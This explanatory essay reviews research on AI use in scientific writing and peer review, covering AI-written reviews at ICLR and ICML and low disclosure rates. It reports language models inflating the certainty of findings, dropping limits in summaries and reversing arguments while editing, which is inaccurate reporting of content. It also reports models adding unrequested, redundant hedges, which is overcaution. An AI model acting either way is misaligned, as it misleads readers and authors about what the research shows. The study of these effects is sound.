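By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. They found that reading ease was 2.4 standard deviations lower in a review with an AI score of 100% than in one with a score of 0%, more than twice the difference for abstracts. AI-assisted reviews were about as long as the others, at roughly 1,100 words.

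Reviews with more AI text also used more words related to theory (up by 0.25 standard deviations) and fewer related to data (down by 0.28). Part of this difference may come from word choice rather than emphasis, because the list of theory words includes "framework" and "mechanism", which a language model might use when discussing almost anything. If the shift in emphasis is real, it would be unwelcome in empirical safety research. For example, a reviewer of a paper on detecting deception should ask how the researchers chose their test cases, and discussing the conceptual framework doesn't replace that.

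AI use in the reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected the paper, but the estimate is compatible with AI reviews lowering the chance of rejection by 8 percentage points or raising it by 17. That range is too wide to support either of two interpretations of the result. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignored these reviews and relied on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. Thiel is more hopeful and concludes that if even uncontrolled AI reviewing doesn't harm decisions, a journal could do better with a system it had trained and tested.

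### Writing in a second language

The best argument for AI assistance is that it can help researchers who have good evidence but struggle to present it in English. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie expects these researchers to gain the most, because their difficulty with English has nothing to do with the quality of their evidence. If AI assistance makes a methods section clear enough to follow, reviewers can at least criticise the methods.

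There is little direct evidence of this benefit. Fourie says that studies of manuscripts fit the pattern but measure output, not the quality of the argument. For example, Kusumegi and colleagues (cited by Gartenberg and colleagues) found that researchers who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who did not. The difference could mean that language no longer limits researchers, or just that papers now take less effort to produce.

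At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language had a desk-rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams, and using AI did not narrow the gap. Among papers that reached reviewers, AI use was associated with more rejections for other teams but not for these teams, which is at best weak evidence that it helped them.

These comparisons might miss a real benefit, because a team's country is only a rough guide to its English and nobody knows how the same papers would have done without AI. Thiel suggests the results may also be disappointing because editors object to how papers from other academic traditions organise their arguments, and call this a problem with the writing. Even if a language model corrected every sentence, the argument would still be organised the same way.

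For someone in this position, which tasks they use AI for matters more than whether they use it at all. The researcher with the probe needed help with articles and verb endings. A language model could correct those without changing the strength of the paper's claims about the experiment, but models often change that too.

### Summaries that claim too much

A summary has to leave things out, and the limits of a finding are easy to cut. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the abstracts and articles they were meant to summarise. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a result broader:

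- It can drop the quantity. "The probe found 41 of 50 hidden passwords" becomes "Probes found hidden passwords".
- It can move from the past tense to the present, so that a result from one experiment becomes a standing fact: "Probes find hidden passwords".
- It can turn a result into advice: "Developers should use probes to find hidden passwords".

The examples are invented, but each step is the kind Peters and Chin-Yee counted. They checked whether the original text had made the broader claim, not whether the claim was true.

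Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When language models summarized the same abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, as did 89 of those by Meta's LLaMA 3.3, but only 40 of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking for accuracy often made broad conclusions more common. With a prompt to avoid inaccuracies, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Language models' summaries of full medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as human experts' summaries of the same articles.

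These models are old, so the rates should not be applied to current models. The test is also strict, since putting a result in the present tense is normal in English and often harmless. The most common change, the loss of quantities, is more serious. Someone using AI summaries to choose which of forty alignment papers to read would have trouble telling a result that held in one small model from one that held in ten.

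### Edits that change the author's certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether language models preserve the certainty of scientific claims when paraphrasing them. They had five models paraphrase 397 single-sentence findings, and used a sixth to judge whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. When the prompt asked for newspaper style, the range was 44% to 75%.

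The model judge is imperfect, but in a check with 129 human annotators, it came closer to their average view than a typical annotator did. Agreement among the annotators was low, so some of the "distortions" are differences that many readers wouldn't notice.

The changes tended to raise certainty, which is more worrying than their number. Across both tasks, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two did each about equally often. In a less thoroughly validated test on 500 whole abstracts, all five raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it.

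Belem and colleagues also told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together these instructions reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The bias towards certainty disappeared, but only because the remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often. An author who asks a model to keep their hedges therefore still has to compare the paraphrase with the original.

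When the models simplified sentences from radiology reports for patients, they changed the certainty of 12.5% to 27% of them, mostly less often than when they paraphrased the same sentences. Repeated paraphrasing of these reports made the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, however, nearly all the change came in the first round, which is slightly reassuring for papers that several co-authors each run through a model.

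Language models can change an argument even when asked to correct only its grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, wrote "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion but deleted "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so the argument no longer made sense.

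The average results show the same tendency as that bad case. When a program placed texts with similar meanings close together, the models' revisions moved the essays mostly in the same direction, and much further than the students' own revisions did. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, some of them about content, so this did not test proofreading alone. An author who pastes a paragraph into a model along with a supervisor's notes would be using it in much the same way.

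Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a language model. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use it, so people without strong views may have let it write more of their essays.

### Asking a model to prepare a paper for review

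The newest evidence shows models weakening claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) had 12 language models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The standard prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, stating that the claim did not hold or that nobody had shown it. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none.

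The prompt strongly affected how often the models added unsupported qualifications. None of the models added any when asked only for polishing, even over three rounds. The qualifications reappeared when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy, and they were most frequent when it told the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

This does not contradict Belem and colleagues, because the main measures here count added doubts and weakened claims and could have missed claims that polishing made too strong. Together, the two experiments suggest that authors may lose hedges they meant when they ask for smoother prose, and that some of the newest models may add hedges the authors don't believe when asked to prepare a text for reviewers.

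Many of the changes that weakened claims were improvements. Two PhD students checked how GPT-6-astra had handled 58 claims against the full papers. The model had changed 48 of them, and both students judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. Whenever both thought that a claim overstated a result or contradicted the paper, both judged the change warranted. The qualifications that models added were less useful. The students checked 60 of these, from three models, and both called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

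Redundant caution can make a paper harder to read. Four other PhD students read GPT-6-astra's versions of 20 paragraphs. They rated the text 5.75 out of 7 for ease of reading when the model had only polished it, and 5.05 when it had addressed reviewers' concerns. Their rating of how certain the authors seemed fell from 4.35 to 3.38 out of 5. However, there were only four readers, and they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. AI reviewers, by contrast, gave the revised paragraphs lower scores after another model had cut out the qualifications, so an author who tests drafts on an AI reviewer could end up adding more and more qualifications.

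Extra caution in an alignment paper is usually less dangerous than extra confidence, but it can still mislead. If every claim in a safety report comes with "these results do not by themselves establish", readers can't tell which claim actually worried the researchers. The PhD students could sort useful doubts from useless ones because they could check them against the papers' results. A conceptual argument about how a future model might behave has no results to check, so only the author knows which doubts were their own.

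## Do polished prose and disclosure still help readers decide what to trust?

Good scientific prose used to take a lot of effort. Teams that explained their work precisely in fluent English had usually spent a long time on it, and people who spend a long time on their work tend to check it. Readers could therefore get some idea of a team's care from the writing before examining the results. The connection was always loose, since plenty of careful researchers write badly. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) call precise writing a "(very imperfect) proxy" for a team's care. Now anyone can get fluent prose from a language model in seconds, whether or not they have been careful.

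How much AI-assisted writing weakens polish as a sign of sound research depends on which papers become more polished. In a hypothetical set of 200 papers, half are sound, and 80% of the sound papers are polished but only 30% of the unsound ones. The polished papers then include 80 sound ones and 30 unsound ones, so a polished paper has a 73% chance (80/110) of being sound. If language models raise the polished shares to 95% and 90%, that chance falls to 51% (95/185), barely above the 50% chance for a paper picked at random.

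| Invented example | Sound papers that are polished | Unsound papers that are polished | Chance that a polished paper is sound | Chance that a rough paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before language models | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| After | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

More of the sound papers are well written than before, which is good for anyone who reads them. But readers were relying on polish being more common in sound papers than in unsound ones, and that difference has almost gone. Rough writing is still a mild warning in this example, but it rarely helps because only 15 of the 200 papers are rough, compared with 90 before. If careless authors relied on language models more than careful ones did, so that 90% of sound papers and 95% of unsound ones were polished, polish would count slightly against a paper.

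### Complex writing and publication

Kusumegi and colleagues found roughly that pattern in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They also used 28,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, because ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers too.

They identified AI-assisted papers with Liang's mixture method, using 2022 abstracts rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the AI sample. They applied the method to each abstract separately and counted a preprint as AI-assisted if a model seemed to have changed more than 10% of the sentences. An abstract has few sentences, so the estimate for any one paper is rough. The estimates correlated fairly well (0.64) with the scores of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but only weakly (0.15 to 0.30) with those of another published method.

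The team counted authors as AI users from their first flagged preprint onwards. These authors then posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who never had one flagged. In a simpler model, the increases were between half a paper and one paper a year. The estimates shrank when the team used stricter cut-offs for AI assistance, but stayed positive.

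This doesn't prove that language models caused the increase. A researcher entering a productive year has more to write up and may start using a language model for that reason. The estimate also leaves out the main AI categories on arXiv, including machine learning and computational linguistics, because AI research was growing so fast for other reasons. Most alignment preprints presumably belong to at least one of those categories, so the 36% estimate doesn't cover them.

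Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract by reversing the sign of its Flesch score, so that longer words and sentences meant a higher value. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed venue if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same pattern appeared in machine learning, in reviewers' scores at ICLR. The pattern also held when the team replaced the Flesch score with a count of promotional words.

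Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". The data don't quite support the word "disguises". The study judges a paper's quality by what peer reviewers decided, and the reviewers marked these papers down, so the language didn't hide weak work from them.

Another explanation is that complexity partly measures how much the model wrote. Language models tend to write dense prose, so the densest AI-assisted papers probably contain the most AI text. Their authors may have had weaker results to start with, much as heavy users of AI at *Organization Science* seem to have submitted weaker papers. Or reviewers may dislike the style.

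Either way, complex writing is a less useful signal to readers who can't tell which papers are AI-assisted. It is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other, so the two trends partly cancel when the groups are mixed.

Complexity isn't the same as polish, since a well-edited paper can consist of short sentences. This study didn't measure polish directly, so it supports the invented example only by analogy.

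The study is also old for this subject. Its detection method relies on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5, and its data stop in mid-2024, when AI users were still a minority of early adopters. Saad and Ting estimate that 87% of astronomy papers in the first half of 2026 were AI-assisted. Once nearly all authors use AI, comparing them with the few who don't might give quite different results.

### Newcomers have the most to lose

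Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who stop relying on prose may instead rely on status, such as an author's reputation or university. arXiv's rule that an established author must endorse first-time authors is already a step in that direction.

Extending the invented example shows how this change hurts unknown authors more than well-known ones. Suppose a reader gives an unknown author's paper a 50% chance of being sound, and a well-known author's paper 80%. Under the old shares, polish would raise these to 73% and 91%. Under the new ones, it raises them to only 51% and 81%. If the reader has time only for papers with at least a 70% chance, polish no longer gets the unknown author's paper read, while the well-known author's polished paper passes in either case.

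Unfortunately, some of the people who benefit most from AI assistance probably also lack established reputations. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to guess which authors were native English speakers. Among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, AI use was associated with a 43% to 89% increase in output, depending on the archive. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the range was 24% to 46%. Researchers in the first group may find it much easier to write a readable paper at the same time as readability stops impressing readers.

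Conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers give newcomers some protection from being judged on reputation, but newcomers who post preprints or forum essays don't have it. Those with an experiment can at least publish their code and data, which still take work to fake convincingly, while those with a conceptual argument about alignment have little to offer except the text.

### Guessing does not work

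Readers could discount the polish if they could recognise AI-assisted writing. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 people, most of whom had submitted or reviewed a machine-learning paper in the previous five years. The test used abstracts of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT, each in three versions: the original, a language model's rewrite, and an abstract the model generated from the rest of the paper.

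About half of the readers had to guess which version they were reading. They were right 35 times out of 98, and chance alone would give about 33. Of the 33 fully generated abstracts, they recognised three and called 20 human-written. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, and text from current models is unlikely to be easier to spot.

The readers were still fairly confident, though some of their reasons were mistaken. One complained of "unnecessarily complicated phrases (most likely generated by an LLM)" in an abstract that a person had written. Another wondered whether a language model had produced text that read like a non-native speaker's English, but a person had written that too. *The great AI witch hunt*, an earlier survey by Hadan and colleagues (2024), found that 17 reviewers for leading conferences on human-computer interaction had similar trouble. According to Akpinar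 and colleagues, those reviewers also found work less credible when they suspected AI. If readers suspect AI more or less at random, or suspect people writing in their second language, those who act on their suspicion will treat some honest authors unfairly and learn very little about the papers.

### Almost nobody tells, unless the form has a space for it

Authors know whether they used a language model, so journals have asked them to say so. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published from 2021 to mid-2025. In January 2025, 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of those policies allowed it if authors disclosed it, and only 27 journals banned it.

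AI text increased just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without, but He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so they couldn't compare the same journal before and after. Some policies may have been too recent to affect papers that had spent months in review. Most policies also permit AI-assisted writing, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce it.

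Authors rarely disclose that AI helped with their writing. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 whose authors disclosed such help, about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. They estimate that in the first quarter of 2025, 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one with a disclosure. If AI assistance was as common in these journals as in biomedical abstracts from 2025, where Holzwarth and colleagues found a rate of 53%, the ratio would be over 120 to one.

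The count of 76 is probably somewhat low because it covers only disclosure statements in the methods and acknowledgements. Some journals ask for the statement just before the references, and a few collect it through the submission system or a cover letter, where readers never see it. But the count would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change the conclusion.

Journal policies seem to have made little difference to honesty either. 70% of the journals had a policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers were in those journals, which is about what one would expect if the policies had no effect. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* also reports no significant difference in disclosure rates.

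He and Bu suggest several reasons why authors don't disclose AI use. Some may not know the rules, or may not know whether the rules cover what they did, since journals that ask authors to disclose "AI use" often don't explain whether correcting a verb counts. Authors may also fear that editors and reviewers will think less of them. The study counted papers and didn't interview anyone, so it can't show which reason matters most. A survey of 777 researchers, which Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) cite in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, suggests that some people don't disclose because they consider their use appropriate or think everybody does it.

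Mohapatra and Pruthi's figures suggest that fear of reviewers' judgment matters less to disclosure than one might think. They found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, compared with 0.43% in journals. Yet conference authors were no less exposed to their reviewers' opinions than journal authors are. The conference papers are more recent, and computer scientists may be more relaxed about AI, but the way the conferences asked probably matters a great deal. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on their use of language models, and EMNLP included a question about it on the submission checklist.

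Of these venues, ICLR is by far the closest match for alignment research. A disclosure in an alignment paper submitted there will probably mention editing, since 96.5% of the ICLR statements do. Only 16% mention code, and 2% mention synthetic data.

Computer scientists surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi saw more need to disclose AI use in generating data and hypotheses than in editing prose. The 109 respondents rated 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always disclose). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96, and editing for readability below 2.5. Scores rose by about half a point if the AI did most of the work with little checking, and fell by about as much if the author supervised it closely.

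Putting editing near the bottom suits experiments better than conceptual arguments, but editing can change even an experiment's claims. As far as its author knew, the rewrite that added "reliably" to the probe abstract was an edit for readability.

A high disclosure rate doesn't mean readers learn much, either. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. In this well-written statement, the authors take full responsibility, describe the help as polishing, and say the model had no part in the ideas or the experiments. Pangram labels the statement AI-generated. It may be true of all 95 papers, but a reader can't tell whether the authors described what they did or pasted in something that sounded right.

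### Less trust in the author, or less belief in the claim?

A reader of the probe paper could think less of the researcher for using a language model and still believe the probe found 41 of 50 passwords. Experiments on disclosure often measure only one of these reactions.

There is strong evidence that people think less of an author who discloses using AI. In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants who learned that a person or organisation had used AI for a task trusted them less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports some of the effect sizes: students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Gentler wording, such as saying that the AI had only proofread, did not remove the effect. The effect was smaller,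 but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, as many machine-learning researchers do.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a perceived lack of legitimacy, because people feel that someone who uses AI isn't doing the job properly. If that is right, the effect should weaken as AI use becomes normal. In their article for the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether this will happen.

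Disclosing AI use seems to have less effect on whether readers believe the claim itself, at least in some settings. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone believed the AI label. The argument raised support for the policy by about 10 points out of 100 on average, with no significant difference between the three groups, and the groups judged it about equally accurate.

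The study could have missed a small penalty for labelling text as AI-written. The 95% interval for the difference between the AI and human labels runs from −2.9 to +0.8 points, and a loss of 2.9 points would be 30% of the average effect. Most human writing appears without a label, and the difference between AI-labelled and unlabelled text was almost exactly zero.

Other experiments do find that people believe the text less:

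- Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, had 547 people read an email or social media post about remote work. Those who learned that the sender had used AI rated the sender as less trustworthy and were also less willing to rely on the information.
- In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, public health messages lost credibility if the source disclosed AI use at the start, and readers retained 17% less of the information. The institution kept its own credibility, but lost a lot of trust if the AI use came out later.
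- *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such research, describes one study in which people rated an AI source as less competent but its advice as equally good, and another in which they found identical arguments less persuasive under an AI label.

The disagreement may arise partly because some texts require readers to trust the author more than others do. Readers could weigh the evidence and reasons in the policy arguments from Gallegos's experiment regardless of who wrote them. An email about how someone feels about remote work offers little besides that person's word. Alignment papers include both kinds of claim. A reader can assess a proof without trusting anybody, but if a company reports that its staff looked for signs of sabotage and found none, the reader mostly has to decide whether the staff looked properly.

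None of these participants were reading research as researchers do. Akpinar and colleagues come closest, because they told the other half of their machine-learning readers which version of each abstract they had. These are the average trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to +2:

| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, then edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
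| Generated by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The rating combines questions about the abstract with questions about the research behind it, so it is closer to a measure of belief in the work than of trust in a person. Readers who knew how an abstract had been written gave higher ratings, the opposite of what Schilke and Reimann's findings would suggest. However, nearly all of the increase was for abstracts that a person had written or drafted, and ratings for generated abstracts barely changed.

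These people plausibly suspected AI everywhere and were relieved to learn that a human had done the writing. But there were only about 35 readers in each group, and Akpinar and colleagues mostly tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether the two groups differed from each other. The information also came from the experimenters, who had no reason to lie about it, unlike an author who writes "we used AI only for editing."

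*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), another experiment with scientific abstracts, found only slight effects from disclosure. People editing an AI-written abstract thought it a little less readable if they knew AI had written it (p = 0.06). Reviewers accepted 77% of the abstracts edited by people who knew and 71% of those edited by people who didn't (p = 0.08). Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, disclosing AI use might be more useful to a co-author revising a draft than to a reader of the finished paper.

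People outside research may react more strongly. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a survey of 1,465 people in Britain, in which 34–40% said they would trust both the science and the scientists less if generative AI had played a part. The question was general, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would treat a particular paper. The result still matters for safety research, some of which is meant for politicians and the public.

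Readers are right to trust AI-assisted papers a bit less if those papers contain more errors. To test whether disclosure helps, researchers would have to give readers sound and unsound papers, with and without a disclosure of AI use, and see whether the disclosure makes readers better at telling sound papers from unsound ones. None of these studies of research writing did that.

### Do the rules punish honesty?

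For a single author deciding what to do about a journal's rule, they probably do. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust whether it was voluntary or compulsory. They also found that trust fell further if somebody else exposed the AI use. So the author has to compare a certain small cost with an uncertain larger one:

> Silence is cheaper if: chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of disclosure

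If exposure did three times as much damage to an author as disclosure (an invented figure), not disclosing AI use would do less damage on average unless the chance of exposure was above one in three. The chance is surely lower than that for most authors, because there are perhaps 40 papers with undisclosed AI use for every one that discloses it, and detectors can't reliably tell polishing from drafting. Many people disclose anyway because they think it's right, and the disclosure rule leaves them worse off than colleagues who keep quiet. Sahebi and colleagues found that readers thought it important for people to disclose AI use but marked them down for doing so.

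*AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) puts much of the blame on the lack of a shared way to interpret disclosure statements. Reviewers know how to treat a declared conflict of interest, but they may disagree about a statement like "we used a language model to edit the text". One reviewer may ignore it, another may take it as a sign of laziness, and a third may object on principle, and the author can't know in advance which of them will review the paper.

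Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that researchers who disclose AI translation also tell reviewers that English isn't their first language, at a conference that hides names so that reviewers won't judge the person. They suggest hiding statements about language help until the review is over. But disclosing AI use at submission can also help authors, who can point to the disclosure if a detector later flags the paper.

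Making disclosure routine would avoid singling out those who disclose, and ICLR has gone some way towards that. But if careful and careless authors all submit the same statement, readers can't use it to tell them apart, just as they can't use polished prose when polish is routine.

More specific questions would help with both problems. JAMA Network's medical journals have asked authors and reviewers direct questions about AI since 2023, as Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues describe in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that conferences require disclosure for a few tasks, such as proposing hypotheses or developing a theoretical framework, and make it optional for editing. They would also ask authors to describe how they checked the AI's work, for example by having two people test the code.

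Alignment researchers would need to adapt this for conceptual papers, where editing can turn into developing the framework without anyone noticing. A disclosure in the probe paper might read, "A language model drafted the discussion from our notes, and we compared every claim in it with the results." This statement is harder to copy into 95 papers, and a reader who doubts it can ask to see the notes.

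## How many peer reviews are written with AI, and do they change decisions?

A reader who can't judge a paper by its prose might rely on peer review instead, but reviewers use language models too. At ICLR and ICML in 2026, AI had some part in about half or more of the reviews. This seems to have only a small effect on which papers get accepted. It could have a larger effect on how carefully reviewers read the papers, but that is harder to measure.

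### Why 10.6%, 20% and 21% are not a trend

Three estimates of AI use in ICLR peer reviews (10.6% in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 21% in 2026) count different things, so they don't show that use grew fast and then suddenly leveled off.

Weixin Liang and colleagues used their mixture method to estimate that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. Because this is a share of sentences, it could mean that ChatGPT wrote every word of one review in ten, or a couple of sentences in nearly all of them.

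The second figure, a share of reviews, comes from Shen and Wang's *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and imitations by a DeepSeek model. Run on the reviews of about 500 papers a year, the detector classed 392 of 1,961 reviews from 2025 (20%) as AI-generated. The third figure comes from Pangram, which classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 (21%) as fully AI-generated. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, AI had edited or written parts of another 39%.

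Estimates of the share of reviews written with AI vary by method, even for the same conference. For ICLR 2024, Shen and Wang's detector gives 7.3%, while *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) got 15.8% with the detector GPTZero. For ICLR 2025, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used Liang's method and found that 26.7% of reviews had more than 15% AI text.

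| Conference | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 10.6% | Sentences substantially modified by ChatGPT |
| ICLR 2024 | 7.3% | AI-generated reviews, by a detector trained on 2021 reviews |
| ICLR 2024 | 15.8% | AI-assisted reviews, by GPTZero |
| ICLR 2025 | 20.0% | AI-generated reviews, by the detector trained on 2021 reviews |
| ICLR 2025 | 26.7% | Reviews with more than 15% AI text, by the mixture method |
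| ICLR 2026 | 21% | Fully AI-generated reviews, by Pangram |
| ICML 2026, AI banned | 48% | AI-generated or mixed reviews, by Pangram |
| ICML 2026, some AI use allowed | 63% | AI-generated or mixed reviews, by Pangram |

Comparisons between years are safer when both years are measured the same way. Shen and Wang's figure nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, and Sharma and colleagues' almost doubled, so use clearly grew fast that year. Neither team covers 2026, so we can't conclude from the 20% and 21% figures that the growth stopped.

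Many of these reviewers probably wrote their own review and had a model polish it. *CoCoNUTS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish polished reviews from fully generated ones by training a detector on what a review says rather than on its style. The training data included human reviews that a model had polished, or translated into Chinese and back, and these were still labelled human. FastDetectGPT, a general-purpose detector, wrongly flagged 53% of the reviews with human content as AI-written. The *CoCoNUTS* detector wrongly flagged 1.3%, although it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data. On real conference reviews, it attributed most AI involvement to polishing, but the share it classified as fully generated rose each year.

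They didn't test Pangram, which labelled only 3.1% of polished reviews "AI" in Saha and colleagues' experiment. The 21% at ICLR 2026 is therefore unlikely to be mostly human reviews polished with AI.

The ICML figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, for which Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Pangram on a sample of reviews and surveyed reviewers anonymously. Of the 1,311 respondents, 50.5% said they had used a language model. No comparable figure seems to be public for NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS forbids main-track reviewers to share submissions with language models it hasn't approved, and reviewers of position papers must promise not to write reviews with AI. The conference has also designed an experiment in which volunteers review with a language model and the organisers log every exchange. Detectors can't show what reviewers ask a model to do, but NeurIPS's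 *AI reviewing experiment* will if it goes to plan.

### Two policies at ICML

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For 2026, it tried two policies in its main track. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as grammar checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors. Position papers, the category closest to conceptual alignment work, had separate reviewers, who were all banned from using language models.

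ICML 2026's organisers chose two policies because reviewers disagreed. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a small survey in which about 40% of past reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule. Authors could insist on the conservative policy if they were willing to follow it in their own reviewing, and they did so for 29% of main-track papers.

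Hidden marks in the papers helped ICML identify some of the reviewers who broke its ban on AI use. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that 506 reviewers used AI in 795 reviews after agreeing not to. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the ban. Each submission must name one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing in that role. A person checked every case, and the organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

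That makes 506 a very reliable minimum for how many of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban broke it. The check mainly caught people who gave a model the paper's file and pasted its answer into the review. Anyone who used a model in another way could easily escape it, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

Other evidence points to much wider use. The check flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, but Pangram found some AI text in 48% of the reviews it sampled from papers under the conservative policy. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, even though ICML had excluded the reviewers it caught. Pangram's figure may be higher than the survey's partly because some grammar checkers, which the policy tolerated, now use language models, and partly because people who broke a promise are less likely to answer a survey about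 it.

The 506 can't be used to estimate a rate for all reviewers either, because they come only from the group that had agreed not to use AI. The organisers ran the same check on the permissive group, where it flagged 2.9% of reviews, and took no action.

Reviewers under the permissive policy also broke rules, with 36.5% of those surveyed saying they had done something explicitly forbidden. About 16% had a model draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% used it to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. This matters for safety papers because a reviewer may report that a proof or an experiment is sound based on a check they did not do themselves. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they couldn't tell what was allowed.

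### ICLR punished errors instead

ICLR 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed the use and took responsibility for the output. Abdulhai and colleagues say ICLR forbade AI-generated reviews, but its published rules did not. The 21% therefore includes an unknown number of reviews that broke no rule.

After complaints about poor AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR (2025) said it would enforce its rules by rejecting papers whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could also have their own papers rejected. Detectors would only flag suspicious cases, and area chairs would then have to find concrete evidence. ICLR said it was already rejecting papers with such faults and promised to report later, but its announcement gives no totals to compare with ICML's 497.

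Looking for errors avoids punishing reviewers because a detector wrongly flagged their style. But a reviewer who submitted a bland AI-generated review with no false statements would have faced little risk of punishment, and area chairs would have had trouble showing that the reviewer had barely read the paper.

### Do AI-assisted reviews give higher scores?

AI-assisted reviews change decisions slightly, but comparing the average scores of AI-assisted and human reviews can't show why. Weak papers might get more AI-assisted reviews, or generous reviewers might be more inclined to use AI. Researchers have used several methods to rule out such explanations.

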